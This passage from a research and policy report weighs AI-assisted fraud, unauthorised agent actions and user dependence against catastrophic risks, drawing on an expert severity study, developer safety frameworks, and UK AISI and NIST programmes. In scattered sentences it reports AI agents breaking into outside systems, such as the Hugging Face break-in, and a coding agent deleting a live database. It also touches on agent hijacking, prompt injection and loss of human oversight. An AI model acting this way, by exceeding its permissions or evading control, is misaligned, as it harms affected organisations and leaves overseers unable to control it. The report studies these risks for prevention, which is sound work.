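California's law will also produce some official data, since companies must report each year from July 2027 how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports will provide little evidence about dependence. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in danger or that companies had become better at noticing them.

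In November 2025 Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Researchers could study the effect of this age limit by comparing 17-year-olds who lost access with 18-year-olds who kept it, since the two groups are otherwise very similar. They would also have to track the 17-year-olds' use of other services, because Character.AI's own records would not show whether a teenager had moved to a general-purpose chatbot. No results from such a study seem to have been published.

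## How these harms are ranked against others

Governments and companies have limited money and staff for AI risks, so they must decide how much attention fraud, unauthorised actions and user dependence deserve compared with risks such as engineered pandemics. The expert study by Saeri and colleagues is the most detailed attempt at a ranking, and this report uses its severity scale to define intermediate harm.

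### What 272 experts expect by 2030

The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers showed them, without names, how others had answered and why, and let them revise their ratings. This procedure, called the Delphi method, aims to clear up disagreements caused by misunderstanding a question while leaving real ones visible.

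MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked experts how likely each risk they knew about was to cause each level of harm between 2025 and 2030. Experts divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels. If a risk could cause several types of harm, they were to use the highest level that applied. They answered once for "business as usual", with no new AI-specific measures, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments.

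The top five risks for expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. None of the three intermediate harms was among them. The table compares dangerous capabilities with the risks closest to the three harms. Unauthorised actions have no category of their own, so the last two rows show the nearest equivalents.

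| Risk | Experts who claimed relevant knowledge | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Fraud and scams | 93 | Over 5% | 5–10% |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 111 | Over 5% | 5–10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 127 | Over 5% | 5–10% |

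The ranges follow from two of the study's general findings. Experts gave every risk more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. Only five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations, and fraud, over-reliance and lack of robustness were not among them.

These averages can hide very different opinions. An average of 5% could mean that every expert said 5%, or that one in ten said 50% and the rest said zero. Saeri and colleagues report that experts diverged sharply on how many points to give to catastrophe but agreed more about the middle of the scale. Expected severity was typically around "substantial". On average, the panel therefore expects something close to intermediate harm from AI risks generally, including some better known for their worst cases.

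To rank the risks, the team turned each set of answers into a single score. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that negligible harm counts as 1, minor as 2 and so on up to 5 for catastrophic, each weighted by its probability. A risk with a 10% chance of negligible harm, 20% of minor, 40% of substantial, 20% of severe and 10% of catastrophic harm would score:

10% × 1 + 20% × 2 + 40% × 3 + 20% × 4 + 10% × 5 = 3.0

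This score gives catastrophes much less weight than a calculation in dollars would. A risk certain to cost $10 billion scores 4. One with a 25% chance of costing $100 billion and a 75% chance of costing almost nothing scores only 2, although its expected loss is $25 billion. The method therefore favours steady, moderate harms, so it does not explain why they rank low.

The scores are very close, so a difference of several places in the ranking may mean very little. Dangerous capabilities scored 3.49 and false information 3.44, although experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 12.8%.

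### Eighth for concern, twentieth for severity

All the experts, whatever their field, also chose up to three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of experts chose them. Over-reliance came eighth, though it ranked 20th of 24 by severity.

Saeri and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. Experts may find risks outside their own field unusually salient. This could affect the votes for over-reliance, which everyone could cast, more than the severity ratings, which came only from those who claimed relevant knowledge. Alternatively, experts may worry about things the severity scale does not fully capture.

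One expert's comments support the second explanation. The expert deliberately left out likely but fixable risks, such as data leaks, and chose risks that would be hard to prevent or reverse. The expert included over-reliance because it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". The severity question did not ask how preventable or reversible a harm was, and the scale has no column for lost skills or psychological harm. So an expert could, without contradiction, rate over-reliance as low in severity and still worry about it more than about most other risks.

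The two explanations could be tested by checking whether the 111 experts who claimed knowledge of over-reliance chose it as often as everyone else did. If they did, a difference between insiders and outsiders could not explain the gap.

The study also splits user dependence between two risk categories. It puts emotional dependence under over-reliance and becoming "cognitively enfeebled" under loss of human agency. Anyone worried about dependence in general had to split their votes or choose one category, which may have lowered both categories' rankings.

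### One question, several readings

Experts seem to have interpreted the severity question differently. On fraud, one added up losses worldwide and wrote that AI-assisted financial scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold, which this expert put at $20 billion a year. That figure matches the scale's $100 billion divided by the survey's five years. Another expert gave a 5% chance of severe harm, but was thinking of a single event in which criminals use AI to manipulate someone with access to a hospital or power grid.

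The choice makes a large difference. The FBI's figure of $893 million a year for AI-related losses comes to about $4.5 billion over five years, which is "severe". The estimate of $8 billion a year based on Gallup's survey comes to $40 billion, which falls between "severe" and "catastrophic". If AI played a part in 12% of the $442 billion that scams are estimated to cost worldwide each year, the five-year total would be about $265 billion, well into "catastrophic". The last figure applies an American share of cases to a very rough estimate of the money lost worldwide, and none of these figures measures what AI caused. But the calculation shows that fraud can reach the top of the scale without any single event that would ordinarily be called a catastrophe. Losses spread over millions of people and five years do not threaten a society's ability to recover as a sudden loss of the same size might.

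The lowest level of harm has the opposite problem. One expert thought over-reliance was very unlikely to cause only negligible harm, because a single court case involving invented citations could cost $10,000. Almost every risk will cause more than $10,000 of harm worldwide over five years.

Experts also disagreed about what counts as AI pursuing its own goals. Some objected that AI has no goals. Another expert gave the example of a coding agent that deletes a table from a live database, which might cost a small company thousands of dollars but would cause "mayhem" if the database held airline passenger records. On that view, the same failure can lead to an ordinary unauthorised action or a disaster, depending on what the agent has access to. Another panellist expected many narrow agents to cause smaller economic and social harms, rather than one very powerful system to cause a single catastrophe.

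Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies, and that their panel of AI risk specialists may be more worried than other experts. They add that domain experts have tended to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though for an event with 800 million deaths instead of one million. The team thinks its results are consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but a difference of that size is easily enough to change which risk ranks first.

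### Ranking by expected loss

The usual way to compare a frequent harm with a rare one is to multiply its probability by its cost:

expected yearly loss = yearly chance × loss if it happens

| Harm | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fraud | Nearly 100% | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Rare catastrophe | 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Rare, larger catastrophe | 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion |

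Fraud costs five times as much on average as the smaller catastrophe but half as much as the larger one. The order reverses at a loss of $500 billion. (The numbers are invented.)

The same calculation works with the panel's probabilities. Steady fraud of $5 billion a year would cost $25 billion over five years. The highest chance of catastrophe for any risk in the study is 21.5%. If the loss were $100 billion, the smallest that counts as catastrophic, that risk would have an expected cost of $21.5 billion and rank slightly below the fraud. But if the loss were $1 trillion, a 2.5% chance over five years would match the fraud, and the panel's estimates are far above that.

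Counting deaths changes the comparison more than any adjustment to the financial losses. US government agencies value preventing a death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. A million deaths at $10 million each equal a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold for the same severity level. A 0.1% yearly chance of such an event has an expected cost of $10 billion a year, twice the cost of the fraud. Anyone who takes AI-enabled pandemics seriously at all will therefore tend to rank them above fraud, and most of the disagreement will be about whether the probability is 0.1% or 0.001%.

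The next dollar should go where it would prevent the most loss, which may not be the harm with the largest expected loss. Suppose $50 million would either cut the $5 billion of fraud by 4% or cut the yearly chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.99%. The first option would save $200 million a year and the second an average of $100 million a year, although the catastrophe has twice the expected loss. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, but they note that decision-makers might want to concentrate on severe risks that existing tools can reduce.

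Their comparison of the two scenarios is only weak evidence on this. With pragmatic mitigations, the experts' estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and 8 for AI pursuing its own goals. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, or their estimates may simply have started higher, and the results don't show which. The researchers also deliberately left the details of the mitigations open, so the experts imagined their own packages of measures.

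### Should catastrophes come first?

Those who would put catastrophes first argue that some catastrophes can't be undone, and that because attention is limited, it should go to the harms that are permanent. A society that suffers a wave of voice-clone fraud can change its banking rules and compensate the victims, but a sufficiently bad pandemic may leave nobody to learn from it.

This argument is good for extinction but weaker for much of what the expert study calls catastrophic. The world can recover from a $100 billion loss, and some smaller harms are permanent for those who suffer them, such as a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. The worst catastrophes are different because they would also leave no one able to repair the damage.

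The argument also depends on societies learning from lesser harms, which they do only if someone investigates them. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the tests continued. Studying intermediate harms may be one of the better ways to prevent catastrophic ones, particularly where an agent's ordinary misconduct and a disaster would have the same cause. If so, the two compete for attention less than the argument implies. Some intermediate harms have different causes, however, and research on why people trust romance scammers, for example, will probably do little to prevent a pandemic.

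### Should present harms come first?

The opposing argument is that people are losing money to fraud now, while nobody has observed an AI catastrophe and experts' estimates of its probability differ by more than a factor of ten. On this view, it seems wrong to neglect identifiable victims for the sake of such an uncertain risk.

Certainty alone isn't enough to rank one harm above another. An expected loss already counts a certain harm in full and a 1% risk at a hundredth of the loss it would cause, so giving the certain harm extra weight counts its certainty twice. Waiting for a catastrophe to provide better evidence would also mean failing to prevent it. Present harms are also less certain than they look, because nobody knows how much of today's fraud losses AI caused.

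A better reason for favouring present harms is that people can find out whether their efforts work. Researchers could compare UK fraud losses before and after payment firms had to reimburse victims, though the comparison would be imperfect. Nobody could tell from the record whether a policy had cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, because most years would pass without one either way. This favours spending on present harms when the expected benefits are similar, but it seems too weak to outweigh a hundredfold difference in what is at stake.

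### Harms that add up

Other researchers doubt that the two groups are so separate. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a powerful AI, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, lesser harms such as manipulation, insecure systems and economic disruption interact and weaken institutions over time, until a shock that society would once have survived causes collapse.

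The argument depends on the harms reinforcing one another, because harms that only add up may never cause a collapse. Suppose fraud costs $5 billion a year. If it stays at that level, losses total $100 billion after 20 years, but people and banks have that long to absorb them. If each year's fraud instead makes the next year's 30% worse, perhaps by destroying trust in phone calls and identity checks, the yearly cost passes $100 billion after 12 years. There is little direct evidence that AI's harms grow in this way. Harms can also shrink as societies adapt, for example when banks delay suspicious payments.

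Li and colleagues make a more modest claim, which they call the trajectory neglect thesis. They argue that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use when they concentrate on vivid disasters, single outputs or identifiable incidents. They give three reasons why such harms are hard to see:

- No striking event draws attention to them.
- It is hard to tell whether the AI caused a change in someone or the person was already changing.
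- Researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a length of time before they can measure anything.

One example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply might be sympathetic and break no rule, so a tester who read any one of them would find nothing wrong. Yet over many sessions the assistant could learn which explanations the user accepts and make the alternatives harder to consider.

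Li and colleagues hypothesise that chatbots may form tighter feedback loops than social media feeds do. A feed mostly selects from existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new answer to the user's latest objection and, if it has a memory, draw on earlier conversations. They argue that low visibility is no reason to take accumulative harms less seriously, but do not claim that these harms are as severe as extinction.

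That much seems right, but low visibility isn't evidence that a harm is severe either. The year-long trends in loneliness among chatbot users are still only correlations, and the randomised trials lasted weeks and found small average effects. The thesis is a good reason to run longer studies, but it isn't a basis for ranking dependence before their results are in.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

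Developers of advanced models publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities require extra safeguards. Most of them focus on catastrophes. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It is meant to address "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That dollar figure is above the intermediate range, so an AI model could greatly increase fraud without reaching a threshold.

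In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause harm on a severe scale. A model that could run millions of romance scams might qualify, but one that helped a single gang presumably would not.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its chapter on safety must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks that could affect society as a whole. The code gives public mental health as an example of what to consider, so a developer who judges the danger of emotional dependence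 large enough could include it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, reviews evidence but sets no thresholds. It covers the widest range of harms, with sections on criminal uses of AI-generated content, reliability and human autonomy.

| Document | AI-assisted fraud | Unauthorised actions | User dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | No threshold | No threshold for ordinary cases | No threshold |
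| Google DeepMind's framework | Only through large-scale manipulation | Only if the model could undermine human control | No threshold |
| EU code | Only through large-scale manipulation, or if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk | Only if people could lose control of the model | Only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Discussed | Discussed | Discussed |

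Developers can act on a harm without setting a threshold for it. OpenAI bans fraud in its usage policies, and in October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a concern about unauthorised actions rather than weapons. Intermediate harms can therefore affect a release, but through internal standards that are harder for outsiders to check than a published threshold.

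### Who is exposed and who can act

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts who would suffer from each risk and who should deal with it. The experts rated AI users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated the finance sector as highly vulnerable to fraud and health care as highly vulnerable to over-reliance.

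MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, notes that the same split exists in aviation and medicine, where the public bears the danger but engineers and regulators are expected to prevent it. Enforceable standards and liability make prevention worthwhile in those industries, but the equivalents for AI are new or missing. An AI developer that invests in safety pays the whole cost and may lose ground to competitors, while most of the benefit goes to others.

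Some experts disagreed with this allocation. On fraud, one compared regulators to judges, who hold criminals to account but are not responsible for crime. On over-reliance, another pointed out that businesses that buy a model can ignore effective safeguards and may have reason to. For example, a company that sells a companion chatbot could lose revenue if its users became less attached.

The UK's reimbursement rule now makes payment firms bear much of the cost of fraud, which they can help prevent by delaying or blocking a transfer. But the rule places no cost on the developer whose model wrote the fraudster's messages.

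## Research programmes on these harms

Most research programmes deal with only one or two of the three harms. The programme that comes closest to covering all three is at AISI, the UK government institute behind many of the surveys, trials and agent tests already described.

### AISI's societal resilience team

In July 2025 AISI published the plans of a new societal resilience team in UK AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*. The team monitors how people use advanced AI and reports on the risks to the UK government. It gives priority to risks that current or near-term systems make possible, that could cause serious harm, and that it thinks it can feasibly track and mitigate. It started with four:

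- critical over-reliance, where people depend too heavily on AI to run things like energy grids and supply chains
- emotional dependence, particularly among young and vulnerable people
- fraud and crime
- financial instability, where the decisions of many AI agents combine to cause a crash

Three of these partly overlap with intermediate harms. Critical over-reliance doesn't cover a student who never learns to write, and an agent that deletes someone's files doesn't clearly belong under any of the four. The requirement that a risk be feasible to track also favours harms that already leave records. The team still chose emotional dependence, which is probably the hardest of the four to observe.

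The team planned to map who uses AI and for what, measure which people and systems are most vulnerable, build ways to monitor risks over time, and test possible solutions. AISI's survey on companionship, its study of Character.AI outages and Stein's count of agent tools fall under the first three kinds of work.

UK AISI has published less on solutions to these harms. Its list of posts up to late October 2026, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes only a few examples. One is a paper on reducing flattery, which found that the way users phrase their messages affects how much a model flatters them.

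### Criminal misuse

UK AISI also studies crime separately. *Our Research Agenda*, which it published in May 2025, covers which crimes AI is most likely to scale up and how much AI adds to what offenders can already do with the internet.

AISI began by testing whether models would comply with requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from a company without alerting its auditors. Another model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. These tests used only text and a single exchange, a limitation acknowledged in the agenda. Mai and colleagues' later study added a follow-up request at each stage of a crime but did not add a comparison group.

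The agenda also proposes a better test, which would measure uplift directly by having some people attempt long criminal tasks with AI and others with only a search engine. AISI's list of posts includes no completed study of this kind on fraud.

The UK AI Security Institute has also built software to look for misuse in public, anonymised chat records. These records are easy to obtain, but professional fraudsters are unlikely to let anyone publish their conversations.

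RealityTest, a benchmark from June 2026, is more directly relevant to romance scams. It measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. Gressel and colleagues also tested whether models admit to being AI, but their test covered only three companies.

### Changes by late 2026

AISI's priorities may have shifted. UK AISI's *Research Engineer*, a job advert from June 2026, lists crime, trust in information, psychological well-being and malicious social engineering among the subjects of a "Societal Impacts" team, but not over-reliance or financial instability. This is weak evidence that AISI has dropped either subject, because the list may be incomplete and the advert doesn't say whether the team is the old one under a new name.

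The Human Influence team studies persuasion, advice and relationships with AI, mainly through randomised trials. According to UK AISI's *Research Assistant*, the team had already completed a large study of how people use and follow personal advice from chatbots. The study addresses the 2025 agenda's question of whether such advice leaves people better or worse off.

Several teams share responsibility for research on unauthorised actions by agents. One began work in 2026 on how agents could cause harm, but its central concern, according to UK AISI's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, is people losing the ability to oversee or shut down AI systems. An agent that deletes a small company's database matters to that team mainly as a warning of more serious harm.

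### Grants to outside researchers

In April 2025 UK AISI also announced 20 grants for outside research on systemic safety, worth up to £200,000 each and selected from more than 300 applications. *Strengthening AI resilience*, published by UK AISI, lists the projects. They include one at the University of Nottingham on how to investigate and learn from AI incidents, and one at Oxford on testing and certifying agents that operate computers.

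None of the 20 project titles mentions fraud or emotional dependence. AISI chose these projects before it published the societal resilience team's priorities, so the omission doesn't show that it ignored those priorities. AISI expected results within 12 months. Its list of posts contains no summary of the findings, but individual teams may have published their own.

The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers universities and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 per project. UK AISI asks applicants to propose research that would not happen without the money (*Grants*). AISI's posts don't list the fund's winners.

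Granted AI, a grants directory, puts the systemic safety fund at £8.5 million in total, and SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* puts the Challenge Fund at £5 million. Their combined £13.5 million is half the £27 million that AISI's Alignment Project has for research on making AI systems act as intended. Only part of the £13.5 million can go to intermediate harms, because both funds also cover other subjects, such as misinformation and attacks on critical infrastructure.

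In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, almost nine times the two funds combined. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* quotes a government statement that emphasises cyber and biological threats. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* says the money will support AISI's testing and research, but does not say how much will go to any particular harm.

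AISI also funded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's search on X for cases of AI systems misbehaving. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the researchers collected more than 180,000 transcripts and identified nearly 700 cases. Milli Chronicle (2026) reports a fivefold increase in such cases between October and March.

Like other counts of what people choose to post, neither figure shows how often AI systems misbehave.

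### US standards for agents

The main US programme deals with unauthorised actions. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents. Collins (2026), in *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*, reports that the agency's concerns included hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of someone else's agent.

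NIST launched an initiative to develop standards with industry, support open-source protocols, and research the security and identity of AI agents. Its announcement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, does not include a budget.

The work on identity concerns how to verify who an agent acts for and what it may do. If a bank could check both before accepting a payment, it could refuse an agent that had permission only to read statements. Chocron and colleagues' tracing method, by contrast, starts only after an agent has behaved suspiciously. Identity checks would work only where businesses turn away agents without identification, because a criminal can leave his agent unregistered. NIST was still at the stage of design principles in late October 2026, when it published the second post in its series on the subject, *Design Tenets for Agent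 Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA also issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an incident as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Including implicit limits is sensible, because AISI's July incident involved conduct that the prompt had not specifically forbidden.

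An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The definition therefore covers the Hugging Face break-in but excludes prompt injection, although the victim's loss could be the same in both cases. The practices are also meant mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, not for a small business whose coding agent deletes its customer records.

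Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance tells developers to coordinate with affected parties, which would have helped the two organisations that did not notice Anthropic's models breaking in. But it is voluntary, so victims still depend on the developer to find the breach and choose to disclose it.

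### Who studies what

Much of the evidence on dependence and delegation comes from developers' own research teams. The table compares the work of these teams and of independent academics with the government programmes.

| Programme | AI-assisted fraud | Unauthorised actions | User dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Tests of criminal advice and persuasion | Simulated attacks and counts of agent tools | Surveys and randomised trials |
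| NIST | Not a stated aim of its agent work | Identity standards and incident practices | Not a stated aim of its agent work |
| Anthropic | Reports on banned accounts | Usage logs and tests of permission requests | Usage records and a trial on learning |
| OpenAI | Reports on banned accounts | Tests of new models | Usage estimates and a trial with MIT |
| Independent academics | Interviews and a week-long trial | Studies of how users grant permission | Trials on loneliness and over-reliance |

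Several programmes test whether agents stay within their permissions. This overlap is useful because the conflict between OpenAI's and AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra would have stayed hidden if only one of them had tested the model.

International research priorities are moving in a similar direction. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, has a chapter on societal resilience that covers monitoring and incident response. The statement does not commit anyone to funding the research.

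### Questions without a programme

None of these programmes has announced a study of how much money AI causes people to lose to fraud. AISI's proposed comparison with a search engine would show whether AI makes offenders more capable, but not whether they steal more. Researchers could possibly study losses using the financial records that police seize from scam operations. If a syndicate adopted AI in some of its teams before others, they could compare the teams' takings before and after. This comparison would be imperfect because managers might give the new tools to their best workers first.

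No programme measures how often agents exceed their permission across different companies' products. Anthropic and OpenAI each study their own agents, using different definitions.

Severe emotional dependence is difficult to study for a different reason, which is cost. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is roughly right, a trial would need about 67,000 people in each group to include 100 with heightened attachment:

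100 ÷ 0.0015 ≈ 67,000

With two groups, a £200,000 grant would come to about £1.50 per person, whereas Zhao and colleagues paid $40 a week. Recruiting only people who already seem dependent would cost less, if enough of them agreed to take part.

A developer could run the trial much more cheaply by changing a feature, such as how warmly the chatbot says goodbye, for a random half of its existing users and comparing the two groups. It would still need to ask some of them about their lives outside the app. An ethics board might reasonably object to making a chatbot more attractive to people who are already attached to it, but testing a less engaging version would be easier to defend.

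### Who should have the data

Leaving this research to developers creates a conflict of interest. They would be measuring the harm done by their own products and deciding what to publish, and they may lose money if the findings are bad. OpenAI, for example, published an estimate of emotional attachment without the error rates that outsiders would need to judge it.

Developers' main reason for limiting outside researchers' access is privacy. Conversations about suicidal thoughts or a failing marriage are among the most sensitive records a company can hold, and users did not write them for researchers. As a compromise, Anthropic shows outside groups only aggregated results. OpenAI set conditions on METR's access after the Hugging Face break-in.

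Privacy is a good reason for developers to withhold transcripts, but it doesn't justify withholding a classifier's error rates, the number of sessions examined or the results of a trial that found harm, because none of these identifies a user.

UK AISI argues that government has a unique role in studying questions that might otherwise be neglected. But its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, and it has a reason not to offend developers because it depends on them for early access to their models. There is little sign that this has softened its findings so far, since it published unflattering results on both companies' models in 2026.

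UK AISI's partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, could help with user dependence because it includes research on how chatbots interact with users in sensitive contexts. The announcement, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, does not mention access to user records. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the project's budget. Developers' money can fund more research, but researchers would still lack the user records they need.

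The EU has gone further by making some data access compulsory. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, including to mental health. The duty applies only to services designated by the European Commission, which generally have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A small companion app would therefore be exempt, even if its users were far more dependent than ChatGPT's.

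An independent auditor could work inside a company of any size, check a random sample of its classifier's decisions and publish only the error rates. A few people would still have to read private conversations, so the company would need either users' consent or a clear legal basis. Asking for consent would protect users better, but those most ashamed of their attachment to a chatbot would probably refuse most often.
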